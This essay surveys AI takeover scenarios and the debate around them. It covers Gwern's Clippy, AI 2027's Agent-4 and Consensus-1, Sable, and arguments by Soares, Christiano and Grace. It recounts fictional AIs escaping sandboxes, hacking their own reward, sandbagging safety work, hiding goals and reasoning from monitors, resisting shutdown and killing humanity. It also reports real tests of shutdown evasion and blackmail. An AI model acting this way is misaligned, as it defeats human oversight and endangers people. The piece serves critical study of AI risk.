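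*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post, argues that the popular version misses the real difficulty, which is giving a machine the values we want, however precisely we word our requests. It says we don't know how to ask for ten paperclips without getting "a massacre". That claim is about machines much more capable than present ones, and it depends on whether they would only appear to share our values. It is plainly too strong as a description of present systems, since people ask them for ten of something all the time and get it. The post's evidence is that some models have already deceived researchers during training to keep values the researchers wanted to remove. This makes the worry reasonable, but it falls far short of showing that a massacre would follow.

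Critics also object to the maximiser's single goal, since real AI systems don't seem to have only one, and people certainly don't. Yudkowsky answers that one goal is just easier to explain, and that a machine with the goal of making both paperclips and staples, or with a hundred different goals, would behave the same way. This is true if none of the goals has anything to do with people. If even a weak one did, a machine with a whole universe to use might leave us a planet.

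In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun doubts that the result would be so bleak and suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". Lantz's game partly supports this view, since its machine writes limericks, solves geometry problems, studies strategy and honours its dead. But the machine does all this for the sake of making paperclips, and at the end it dismantles its strategy engine for trace amounts of wire.

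### The corporate reading

Some readers think the story is really about companies. One critic quoted in *2017* found the game's parallel with capitalism "hard to escape", because financial markets are already an intelligence that nobody controls and that subordinates the planet to profit. The first stage fits this reading well, since the machine advertises, speculates on the stock market, buys out its competitor and gains a monopoly, all of which a human executive could do. In *Accelerando*, Manfred's companies had already gone further by operating without employees.

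Bostrom answered part of this in a 2003 paper, where he denied that corporations are superintelligences. He argued that they are too loosely organized to count as single minds and do many things worse than one person can. He gave the scientific community as a similar case, since nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. His argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks we have already lived with superintelligence and survived. The story could still be relevant to companies, though, because an organization can harm people through indifference without being cleverer than they are.

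Lantz's machine stops resembling a company when it releases the HypnoDrones. A company needs customers, and the people who run it need food and air, so even a ruthless one has some reason to keep the planet habitable. Governments can also tax, fine or close it. The machine spends the first stage raising public demand for paperclips, but only to earn money for making more of them. Once it no longer needs money, it stops selling and keeps every clip.

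## Takeover stories by writers on AI risk, 2022 to 2025

In Gwern's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a model in training reads an old web page about an evil paperclip maximiser called Clippy, starts to suspect that it is Clippy, and wipes out humanity within a month. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, wrote the story as scenario fiction, which shows how an author thinks the future could unfold. He wanted readers to imagine how the kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew about could be enough for a hard takeoff, in which an AI becomes unstoppable within days.

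### How HQU becomes Clippy

A researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company, runs his program, HQU, one more time because a reviewer has asked for error bars. HQU breeds other programs by testing variants of them on a huge range of games and other tasks. It gives more computing power to the variants that earn the most reward, a number that separate software calculates. An international agreement requires companies to report very large runs, but this one falls below the limit. A reportable run would need a month's notice and an ethics board's approval, and he would miss his deadline. He starts the run and goes out to the bars of San Francisco.

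In Gwern Branwen's 2022 story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", an AI called HQU comes to see itself as an agent in a world at three in the morning. The company's graphs show a small bump, but nobody is watching them. HQU understands that its reward comes from software running on computers much like its own, and it has already learned how to manipulate software.

HQU then reads a web page about Clippy. Somebody had censored the training text for politically sensitive terms, which didn't include "paperclip". Part of HQU's training is to predict text, and working out what a character wants helps to predict what the character will say next, so HQU plays the part. While doing so, it notices that an evil AI whose makers didn't know how to align it would have been trained much as HQU was, on endless random tasks with an occasional penalty for killing a simulated human. The idea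 "I am Clippy" slightly improves HQU's predictions, so it survives into later rounds of training. HQU gives the idea a probability of about 0.001 percent, reasoning that the web page is fiction but that people often write fiction about real things.

A review of a game about paperclips leads HQU to imagine Clippy seizing the computers that calculate its reward, setting the reward higher, and taking over the world so that nobody can ever interrupt it. HQU estimates that this would bring far more reward than it has ever earned. It knows that its makers would call this cheating, but Gwern writes that it "just doesn't care".

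A probability of 0.001 percent is one in a hundred thousand. If an ordinary task earns one point, behaving like Clippy has the higher expected reward if success would earn more than a hundred thousand points, and HQU expects far more than that. It begins to favour what Clippy would do, such as learning to break into computers. HQU then notices that it has been learning this, takes it as a sign that it is Clippy, and raises the probability to 0.1 percent. In Gwern's story, the probability rises by "1 log odds" an hour. If he means natural logarithms, the odds multiply by about 2.7 every hour, and HQU would reach an even chance in about seven hours. HQU can settle the question sooner by breaking out of its test environment, because Clippy would do that and a safe AI would not. It breaks out, and from then on Gwern calls it Clippy.

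HQU had no existing identity to discover, though. If a man suspects that he is a thief and steals a watch to find out, the theft doesn't show that he was a thief before. HQU's payoff doesn't depend on its identity either, since any program that controlled the computers could set the number to any value. The 0.001 percent therefore explains less than it seems to, and the web page mainly gives HQU a plan to follow.

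### From one copy to an empty Earth

Outside MoogleBook, Clippy has a single copy of itself on somebody else's machine and doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. Its best strategy is to lie low for years if nobody has, but if somebody has, it may not survive the night. Clippy feels sure that nobody has noticed, and the researcher is in fact asleep and will sleep through his alarm. But because it is "not 100.00% sure, and the rewards are enormous", it hurries, which Gwern calls the biggest mistake it would ever make.

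Clippy steals money, rents computers, spreads to about a billion devices and sets people against one another online. The only effective warning comes from LevAIthan, an AI at the American national laboratories. Its cautious builders have divided it into many parts, each less capable than a person, which may communicate only in messages that people can read. This makes LevAIthan safe but slow. When it finally understands the situation, its managers receive the summary "push the big red button now, you monkeys". They have no authority to do so, so they rerun the analysis in case of a false alarm, and Clippy arranges LevAIthan's destruction in the meantime. Later in the week people shut down large parts of the internet. This mostly stops the companies that obey the rules, and a much stronger Clippy2 comes online the same day.

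In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern describes the end of humanity so indirectly that many readers missed half of it. In one passage, he mentions tiny machines that turn people into "gray goo" and calls their design, which borrows loosely from living cells, a "final compliment to biology". In the next, he lists things that people are supposed to do, from brushing their teeth to keeping nuclear arsenals secure, and notes that they often don't. He complained in the story's LessWrong discussion that readers kept overlooking the nuclear war and the artificial plagues.

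The narrator then explains at length that Clippy2 has no consciousness and only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", and adds in brackets that the deaths are real. When a reader asked Gwern whether he meant this, he said he was making fun of people who insist that AI can never "really" do something. He argued that if a machine can fold proteins and fly drones without consciousness, consciousness is irrelevant to safety.

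Clippy wants a high number in a reward counter and, despite its name, never makes a paperclip. It kills people to keep its computers safe. Then it considers the stars. Space is probably empty, but again Clippy can't be entirely sure, so it launches the remaining missiles. Gwern titles the last three parts "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" and leaves them blank.

### Objections from Gwern's readers

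Several people in the LessWrong discussion doubted that HQU would turn into Clippy. A reader, mlogan, pointed out that the web also has plenty of text about well-behaved AIs, so HQU might just as well have concluded that it was one of them. Trying good behaviour first would also make sense, because HQU could switch to Clippy's plan later and lose little. Another reader answered that stories about friendly machines describe complicated goals quite unlike HQU's, and so offer it no ideas for earning more reward. That answer is fair if HQU is looking for a plan, but it makes HQU's identification with Clippy even harder to follow.

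A reader called jbash asked, in effect, why Clippy would need to take over the world. Computers can store a value for infinity, and infinity plus infinity is still infinity. A machine that set its reward to infinity once would gain nothing by collecting it again, and could leave humans alone. Charlie Steiner suggested that HQU's predictions might use a number format that has no infinity. HQU would then always prefer more rounds to fewer, and would again have a reason to take over.

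Training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward in the past, and Gwern's HQU has never earned reward by taking over the world, so it is not obvious why it would act on a reward it has only predicted. The idea isn't absurd, since HQU has learned to plan with an internal model and score the results, but the story assumes this step more than it explains it.

A commenter who worked on cryptography said that no real cryptocurrency uses the kind of calculation that Clippy exploits to get rich, and that a copy of HQU scattered over rented computers would run at less than a hundred-thousandth of its original speed. Gwern replied that cryptocurrency developers make unbelievable mistakes every week. He had linked a reference to nearly every claim, and a reader called Jiro described this as a Gish gallop, the debating trick of making more weak arguments than anyone has time to answer. Another reader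 pointed out that Gwern was making one argument and supporting each step, and that anyone who doubted a step could check it. LGS checked one and found a paper that didn't seem to support the claim, though a third reader thought LGS had misread the paper. Gwern's site now hides the links until the end, so that newcomers who dismiss the story as jargon can then see how much of it has a source.

The best objection is that Clippy needs the people it kills, because it runs on electricity and people operate the power stations, mines and lorries. PoignardAzur accepted that it could kill humanity but expected it to spend the following years struggling to maintain its whole supply chain with only the robots it had already built. Gwern answered that a few computers need much less power than a whole civilization, which would leave Clippy plenty of time. This resolves the problem of electricity better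 than the problem of spare parts, since Clippy kills the people who maintain its equipment before it has replacements for them. Butler's machines looked after people because they needed that maintenance.

### Goals that nobody chose

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, appeared online in April 2025 as their best guess about the coming years. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The scenario follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain, which builds a series of AIs to speed up its own research. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that doesn't seek reward. Each copy is better at AI research than any person and about fifty times as fast.

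Agent-4's goals form over several kinds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which makes it able to imitate any author but leaves it harmless. OpenBrain then successfully trains it to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Further training, which rewards success at long, difficult tasks, changes these goals. Honesty sometimes gets in the way of success, so the model's idea of honesty loosens until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. The model also learns to gather information and resources, since these help with nearly everything. At first it reasons each time about how they will make it a better assistant, but this reasoning uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it. The model ends up pursuing information and resources for their own sake.

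In this last step, instrumental goals turn into final ones, which Bostrom's theory of instrumental convergence doesn't require. This happens to people too. A man who saves all his life for retirement may find at seventy that he can't bear to spend the money. Agent-4 finishes training with a complicated mix of goals, which *AI 2027* summarizes as doing more AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and not losing power or being shut down. A single copy doesn't mind being switched off, because that happens constantly in ordinary work, but the copies as a group do mind. Agent-4 defends itself more like a company than like an individual such as Omohundro's chess robot.

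In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has almost no concern for what humanity wants, about as much as most people have for the preferences of insects. *AI 2027* also compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must, which better explains why it bothers to lie. The story presents this as one hypothesis about how training would go, chosen because the plot needed one, and says that researchers have reached no consensus.

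In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell the story of Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic sets to work overnight on famous mathematics problems. They use the human taste for sweetness to explain how Sable could want things that nobody trained it to want. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Nobody who knew only what those ancestors ate would have predicted diet cola. Yudkowsky and Soares leave Sable's preferences vague because their argument requires only that living, happy people are not the most efficient way to satisfy those preferences.

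According to the introduction to Faggella's interview *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*, Joshua Clymer is an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research who previously worked at METR, which tests AI systems. In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), an AI called U3 is trained with help from its predecessors in loops of self-improvement. It develops goals that its makers didn't intend and hides them by acting cooperative. Some people at the company worry that they can no longer follow its thoughts, but the work continues because of competition with other firms and countries.

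In AI 2027, Agent-4's makers can't follow its thoughts. Its predecessor, Agent-3, stopped reasoning in English in early 2027 and switched to long lists of numbers, which carry over a thousand times as much information at each step. AI 2027 guesses that this change will come because it improves performance. It also acknowledges that if the AIs that first automate AI research still think mostly in honest English, bad goals will be much easier to notice and the story becomes more hopeful.

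### Why people are in the way

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, which suggests it had been doing the job badly on purpose. A whistleblower tells the newspapers, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The short version of AI 2027 adds that the committee members stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. They vote six to four to continue. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

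The takeover takes more than two more years, and most people enjoy that time. Agent-5 becomes the best adviser officials have ever had. *AI 2027* deliberately gives it no power to hypnotize people with words, and says the plot would work if it were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. In 2029 it makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. Publicly, both governments replace their AIs with a joint successor called Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish but actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and nearly everyone lives on a generous income. People trust Consensus-1 more with each week that passes without treachery. The AI in *Universal Paperclips* also cures cancer to earn trust, but Consensus-1 gives people time to get used to it.

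In *AI 2027*, robot factories cover their special economic zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. For about three months, Consensus-1 builds around the places where people live. Then it finds them "too much of an impediment" and kills almost everyone within hours using biological weapons. *AI 2027* spends several pages on how Agent-4 acquires its goals, but beyond that phrase it hardly explains why a machine about to spread through the solar system needs the remaining farmland so soon. One possible answer is that the machine loses something by waiting and almost nothing by killing, but the reader has to supply that argument.

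The order of events answers the objection about power stations. Clippy kills people and then has to keep the power running, whereas Consensus-1 already has an economy of robots that mine, build and repair before it kills anyone. Clymer's U3 makes similar preparations, with hidden industrial bases and human collaborators, who resemble the berserkers' goodlife. It uses false intelligence to start a war between the major powers, then releases engineered diseases. U3 does this to break human resistance, which makes it closer to Skynet than Consensus-1 is, since nobody is resisting Consensus-1.

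Sable still needs human workers when it attacks. It releases a disease that causes cancers in the survivors, who then depend on AI for treatments and hand over more and more of the economy because so many people are sick or dead. Later Sable can build whatever it wants without human workers, and the waste heat from projects that have nothing to do with people makes the Earth too hot for the last of them to survive. Of the four machines, Sable at the end comes closest to pure indifference, much like the minds in *Accelerando* that darken the sky and kill the plants.

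### Brain scans and office workers

In a sense, Consensus-1 keeps more of humanity than the others do. Its robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies "for future study or revival". The scans are not yet uploads, because nobody is running them. Someone who accepts Parfit's view of survival could regard the victims as asleep if the machine eventually runs their scans, but the story leaves open whether it does. The same memory bank holds the genomes of animals and plants. An indifferent AI could still keep all this, since information takes up little room and might be useful.

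The other remnant is harder to explain that way. By 2035, data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. AI 2027 describes "bioengineered human-like creatures" living among them that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They spend all day in office-like settings, looking at reports of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

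The corgi-like creatures in "AI 2027" can be read as a leftover from training. Agent-4 began as a copy of Agent-3, which tended strongly to do whatever looked good to its supervisors. On this reading, Agent-4 kept a taste for approval but no particular attachment to the people who had given it, so its successor makes a species that approves more readily. AM, in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", keeps Ted because it cannot breed an audience of its own.

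Sable and Clippy leave no survivors. U3 confines a few survivors in managed environments, which isn't strictly removal, though they have no say in what happens to the Earth.

### Stories as arguments

*AI 2027* tells a story because, it says, most claims about the future are frustratingly vague. It was written one period at a time up to an ending, then discarded and rewritten the same way. About 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, informed the plot, and more than a hundred people gave feedback. *AI 2027* says it wasn't written to reach any particular conclusion. The ending in which everyone dies came first, and a more hopeful branch, in which the committee votes to slow down, was added afterwards. It compares the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are worth playing even though no real war would follow the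 script.

A concrete story also gives critics specific events to dispute. A reader who doubts the theft of Agent-2 or the deal with China can write a different continuation, and AI 2027 announced a plan to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. According to AI 2027, much of the project's value would have been lost if it had merely asserted that a sufficiently clever machine would find some way to win.

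Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable's story as one extinction scenario among many and are confident in the outcome rather than the details. They compare this to chess, where an amateur facing the best program can't predict its moves but knows who will win. The comparison holds if the contest has already begun and neither side can withdraw. But humanity can still decline to take part, and it starts with all the power stations, whereas chess players start with the same pieces. A comment on a review of their book at The Argument objects more generally that arguments from our superiority to less intelligent things rest on examples too specific to generalize. Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to the book's conclusion, thought Sable's story sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction.

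Each event added to a scenario makes the whole less probable. If a plot needs ten things to happen and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole plot has a chance of about 11 percent. Yet detail makes a story more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a specific chain of events more likely than a vaguer outcome that includes it. *AI 2027* says that it depicts one of many possible futures, but readers are unlikely to calculate how improbable the full sequence is.

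Such stories can still be useful as arguments, because many of them answer the common question of how software could possibly kill anyone, and one workable route is enough to answer it. In the discussion of Gwern's story, Davidmanheim wrote that the point was to show that nearly every familiar reason for expecting AI to stay safe fails somewhere along the way, not that this particular failure was likely. A story can only show this if each step is possible, so the objections about spare parts and imaginary rewards matter because they question whether some steps are.

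When an author calls a takeover "plausible," readers can disagree about how likely that makes it. An argument about Gwern's links turned into a long exchange about the word. Habryka had called an idea plausible while giving it about a 1 percent chance. Rob Bensinger usually took the word to mean at least 10 percent, and in this case he had understood it to mean more than 50 percent.

Human error is a further difficulty, since the author decides who makes the mistakes. Clippy gets loose because a tired man wants to meet a deadline, and Agent-4 stays in service by two votes, so one person changing sides would have tied the committee. *AI 2027* seems to accept this, since both its endings start from that vote. The story is therefore partly an argument about institutions. A reader could accept everything in it about Agent-4's goals and still think that a real committee would have voted to stop,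 or that a real company would never have let the matter reach a committee.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended *AI 2027* because it helps people notice important questions, though he acknowledged that nobody can predict the future. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry's claims, partly credited the scenario for the wariness about AI, according to The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*. The article also described tests in which an OpenAI model bypassed a request to shut down and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer whose fictitious emails it had read. These tests make the middle of such stories easier to believe, because the models acted against the people in charge even though nobody had given them a grudge. They are much weaker evidence for the ending, which also requires a machine that can run the world afterwards.

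### The dates in AI 2027

The title of *AI 2027* misled some readers about the forecast. When the scenario appeared, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, an AI about as capable as people across the board, but their median estimates were later. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer and much faster. Co-author Eli Lifland's median estimate for its arrival was 2030. The authors thought progress from 2027 on could easily be up to five times slower or faster than they described.

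The AI Futures Project has revised AI 2027 several times. In July 2025 an update to its model delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. In November it added a note saying that it did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, and in December it replaced a graph after finding that it had drawn the original curve incorrectly. Early in 2026 it graded the predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had been roughly two thirds as fast as in the scenario. If everything after April 2025 were delayed in the same proportion, the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2028, and Consensus-1 would turn on humanity around the beginning of 2033.

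Kokotajlo had forecast AI progress fairly well before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a rougher scenario that anticipated export controls on AI chips, training runs costing a hundred million dollars and models that reason step by step. This is a good reason to take his forecasts of technology seriously. His predictions about the goals of such systems have been tested much less, because nobody has yet built one like the story's Agent-4.

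## Would an indifferent superintelligence remove humanity?

Two years before *AI 2027*, Nate Soares had offered a reason why a machine like Consensus-1 might kill everyone for the land they live on. It appears in "But Why Would the AI Kill Us?" (2023), an essay about what a superintelligence would do with living things if it were truly indifferent to them. He was expanding on a remark that Yudkowsky (2008) made in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, about an AI that has no feelings towards people but can find other uses for their atoms. Spelled out, the reasoning has six premises:

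1. The superintelligence is indifferent to living things.
2. More matter and energy would always serve its final goal a little better.
3. The Earth and its sunlight are worth more to it than they would cost to take.
4. People left to themselves might build a rival superintelligence, and removing them is cheaper than watching them.
5. People can't offer it anything worth as much as what they use up.
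6. It is able to remove them.

In Soares's argument, an indifferent superintelligence removes humans because it needs resources and fears rivals. Either motive could be enough on its own, so he calls the outcome overdetermined. He doesn't argue in the essay that a real AI would be indifferent. When readers kept raising this in the comments, he replied with some exasperation that it was a different question.

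Soares puts more weight on energy than on atoms. He recalls, without having checked for years, that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same spot. That is about right for dry land. But burning everything alive on Earth would yield about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in a day or two, and the whole Sun gives off that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A machine might use the forests for a head start in its first week of freedom, but it would have no use for them once it had surrounded the Sun. By then, the loss of sunlight would have frozen them.

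### A hole in the shell

Such a machine could leave a gap in its shell so that sunlight still reached the Earth. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled the distance *d* to the Earth, it is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc with an area of π*r*². Its share of the light is therefore

π*r*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*r* ÷ 2*d*)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m ÷ 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

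or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Over a year, the gap would cost the machine what the Sun puts out in a seventieth of a second.

In a 2024 post, Yudkowsky used this figure to argue against some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, who had claimed that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He pointed out that the same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and that Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he can afford it. Similarly, a machine that places no value on people has no reason to accept even a small loss to spare them.

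Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put the total at about $100 million, which is more than a million times the $77 in Yudkowsky's example. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault gives to causes he cares about. He could spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he did would depend almost entirely on his wanting to and hardly at all on his fortune. This is a good answer to people who argue that a superintelligence would spare Earth because the solar system is so large. It also means that we can infer very little from the machine's wealth about whether it would spare us or remove us, since that depends almost entirely on whether it has any reason to want us alive.

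Sunlight is also the smallest part of what the machine would give up by sparing the Earth. The Earth contains a few thousandths of the mass of all the planets, a share millions of times larger than its share of the sun's light. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thought the AI would mainly lose time. An AI that built as fast as it could would wreck the climate with the by-products of its industry, much as Sable does, and keeping the planet livable would slow it down. He guessed that the delay would be a month rather than a year.

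### A very slight concern

Christiano estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wild places they will never visit or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano expects AI systems to have messy preferences too, and he couldn't name any intelligent system that reliably cares about nothing but its own task. He still thought that an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, mostly for reasons other than using their atoms.

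One of Yudkowsky's readers complained that he had written three thousand words against weaker opponents without addressing Christiano, whose argument Carl Shulman, another researcher, had endorsed almost in full. Soares had already partly answered that argument. He thinks an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but that it would then make an improved version instead of keeping the originals. People who love nature might similarly redesign animals so that none of them suffered, if they could. In *AI 2027*, for example, creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything satisfy a leftover preference of Agent-4's, but this does not help the humans.

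Another reader pointed out that an AI willing to pay a dollar for your survival might still let you die. Once it had taken the Earth apart, air and food would be expensive manufactured goods, and a dollar wouldn't buy much of either. This doesn't really contradict Christiano, because he was estimating the cost of leaving the air where it is. An AI with a slight concern for people would have to act on it before it started taking the Earth apart.

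Christiano and his critics are in effect arguing about whether the machine would be indifferent. One reader suggested a reason why even an indifferent machine might spare humanity. The reader asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. A superintelligence may one day meet others from distant stars, and they might hesitate to make agreements with a machine known to have destroyed its makers. Someone else replied that humans are a type of rock to a superintelligence and can't negotiate, so breaking them wouldn't damage its reputation. The reader's reason is weak, since it depends on strangers who may not exist and may not care, but it might be enough when sparing humanity would take only a billionth of the machine's resources.

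An indifferent machine might also keep only scans of people, which would take fewer resources than keeping them alive. Soares grants that such a machine could scan human brains before destroying them, in case it later met aliens willing to buy the scans. Consensus-1 may have kept its collection of scans for a similar reason.

### Trading with a superintelligence

People might instead earn their sunlight by trading with the superintelligence. In the early nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes 10 sausages in 6 hours and 15 hot dog buns in 4, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. To have 30 sausages and 30 buns each without trading, Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's sausages,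 Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Ricardo compared countries that trade with countries that leave each other alone, and assumed that the Sylvanians would go on existing. Freedonia might do better still by taking their land. Horses could pull carts just as well after the car arrived, but owners sent many to the glue factory because their work no longer paid for their hay. Trade would protect us only if people could produce more of what the machine wants from a given amount of sunlight than the machine could, and Yudkowsky thinks that would be odd.

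People who agree with him often say that we don't trade with ants. In "We Don't Trade with Ants" (2023), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that we would if we could talk to them. Grace calculates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar. For $5 a day, it could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear pipes, spy, and look for smoke inside walls. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or promise them anything in return. An AI could easily talk to us, so the comparison fails.

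Grace adds that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If the ants in a kitchen understood an offer, we would gladly put honey in the garden in exchange for their leaving. But that trade works because the ants have a garden to go to. If the machine wants the whole planet, people would need somewhere else to live, and it would have to leave that place alone too. Grace concedes that AI systems will probably do everything humans can do at some point, which would make us less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. Her argument works best for a long middle period in which AI is powerful but still has odd jobs for people.

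The biophysicist Gregory Stock is more confident that a superintelligence would find humans useful. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), an extract from his book, he argues that AI would prefer space because it works best in a cold vacuum and "abhors water". Meanwhile, he says, people dig up its minerals, build its power stations and neglect their families to make it cleverer. He then describes how an AI could get rid of us if it tired of us. It would wait a hundred years until robots did all the work, then switch itself off without warning. After 95 percent of humanity had died within months, it would reboot and hunt down the rest.

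Stock doesn't expect a superintelligence to remove humanity, but his plan undermines his case. The plan works because robots have taken over the servants' jobs by then, so we stay useful only as long as Butler expected. The machine's preference for space doesn't protect us either, since it can have both space and the Earth.

### Guarding against a rival

Even if the machine had more matter than it could use, fear of rivals would give it a motive to remove humanity. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might be a serious opponent. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than building everything to withstand whatever they came up with next. Psychband gave Ixmal similar advice about a single cell.

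Shulman answered that a machine could assign several superintelligent guards to every person on Earth, using little more energy than those people's bodies already do. Stross's Eschaton needs less, relying mostly on a warning and a few agents. If a superintelligence can guard people with so few resources, it has hardly any reason to kill them out of fear of rivals.

A less capable AI can't watch everyone, may expect somebody to shut it down soon, and may be competing with other AIs. Christiano considered competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because being a few days faster could win one AI a far larger share of everything, and saving those days might require ignoring what happens to people. Clippy, which can't be sure that nobody has noticed it, therefore illustrates the motives of a less capable AI better than the calm, enormous minds in *Accelerando* do.

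But an AI as weak as that may not be able to kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that an AI could cause a catastrophe without any hostility, but they say that extinction needs a separate argument. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some of them adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody intervened in time, why the survivors died too and why they couldn't recover. They also distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, without any influence over the future. Stross's settlers on Saturn, who have free monster trucks, live in roughly that condition. Leaving us like that would take a machine very few resources, and it would also end the threat from the rival.

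### Golem XIV

A powerful machine could also be indifferent to us and not want our matter. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the full book in 1981. It consists mainly of lectures by a supercomputer that the American military built to plan strategy. Golem has no interest in American supremacy and doesn't change its mind when its owners threaten to dismantle it. It ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists about evolution and itself. It tells them that organisms exist to transmit the genetic code, and that people flatter themselves when they look for a grander purpose in it. For a while Golem stays at a level where it can still talk to humans, and then it falls silent.

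In Lem's book, Golem wants to think further than it has, and it spares people because they are neither in the way nor much help, not out of affection. A second machine, Honest Annie, is more advanced and has even less to say to them. Being abandoned by a superior mind is humiliating, but people survive it.

Omohundro would ask why Golem doesn't take more computers, since a mind that wants to think further could presumably use them. Lem answers that greater minds lie beyond barriers that a mind can't cross just by getting bigger. He invented these barriers, like the wormholes in *Singularity Sky*, but we don't know that the idea is false. More hardware might bring very little improvement beyond a certain point.

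Yudkowsky argues against hoping for easygoing machines. If an OpenAI system escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. Lem's generals, who had paid for a strategist, would presumably have done the same. Yudkowsky also compares AI to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without any passion for pawns. A version that gave some pawns away when it was sure of winning would be harder to build.

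His reply shows that companies will keep making AI systems that work hard, but not that such a system would try to take the whole Sun. Stockfish, for example, has never tried to get anything outside the game. Yudkowsky has a more technical argument that a superintelligence would. If training gives a machine a hundred goals, at least one will probably concern the world at large and benefit from a little more energy. He offered this argument with some hesitation, because he thinks it invites clever misunderstandings, and it rests on a guess about training that nobody has been able to check. But the argument for removal doesn't require every superintelligence to seek that much energy. One machine like Lantz's paperclip maker would be enough to darken the sky, even among ten like Golem, unless the ten cared enough to stop it.

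### Whether a wise mind would stay indifferent

Many people expect that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realize that killing everyone is wrong. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon turn this into an objection to the usual argument for existential risk from AI, which they think uses "intelligence" in two senses. The machine that escapes our control has more of the general intelligence humans have, which includes the ability to question a goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find the best way to reach a fixed goal.

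A Go program with only instrumental intelligence would never consider anything beyond moves in the game. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that it can't win while switched off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could realize this would not also realize that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They list other thoughts that, they say, believers in orthogonality must claim the machine can't have, such as that stabbing a person hurts and should be avoided, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one.

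A superintelligence would certainly understand moral ideas, because it couldn't predict people without understanding pain and promises. Believers in orthogonality deny only that it would have to act on those ideas. Similarly, an atheist scholar can know exactly which foods a religion forbids and still eat them.

Müller and Cannon discuss this gap between insight and motive. Immanuel Kant thought that greater rationality brings both a better grasp of what is right and a stronger motive to do it. David Hume thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Moral realists, who hold that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, need something like Kant's view if they expect a wise machine to be safe. In his exchange with Caplan, Yudkowsky rejected that view by including the claim that "moral internalism is false" under the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom makes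 a weaker claim, that even if a moral belief might supply some motive, a strong enough desire for something else could override it. His position seems easier to defend, since people with a conscience often do terrible things.

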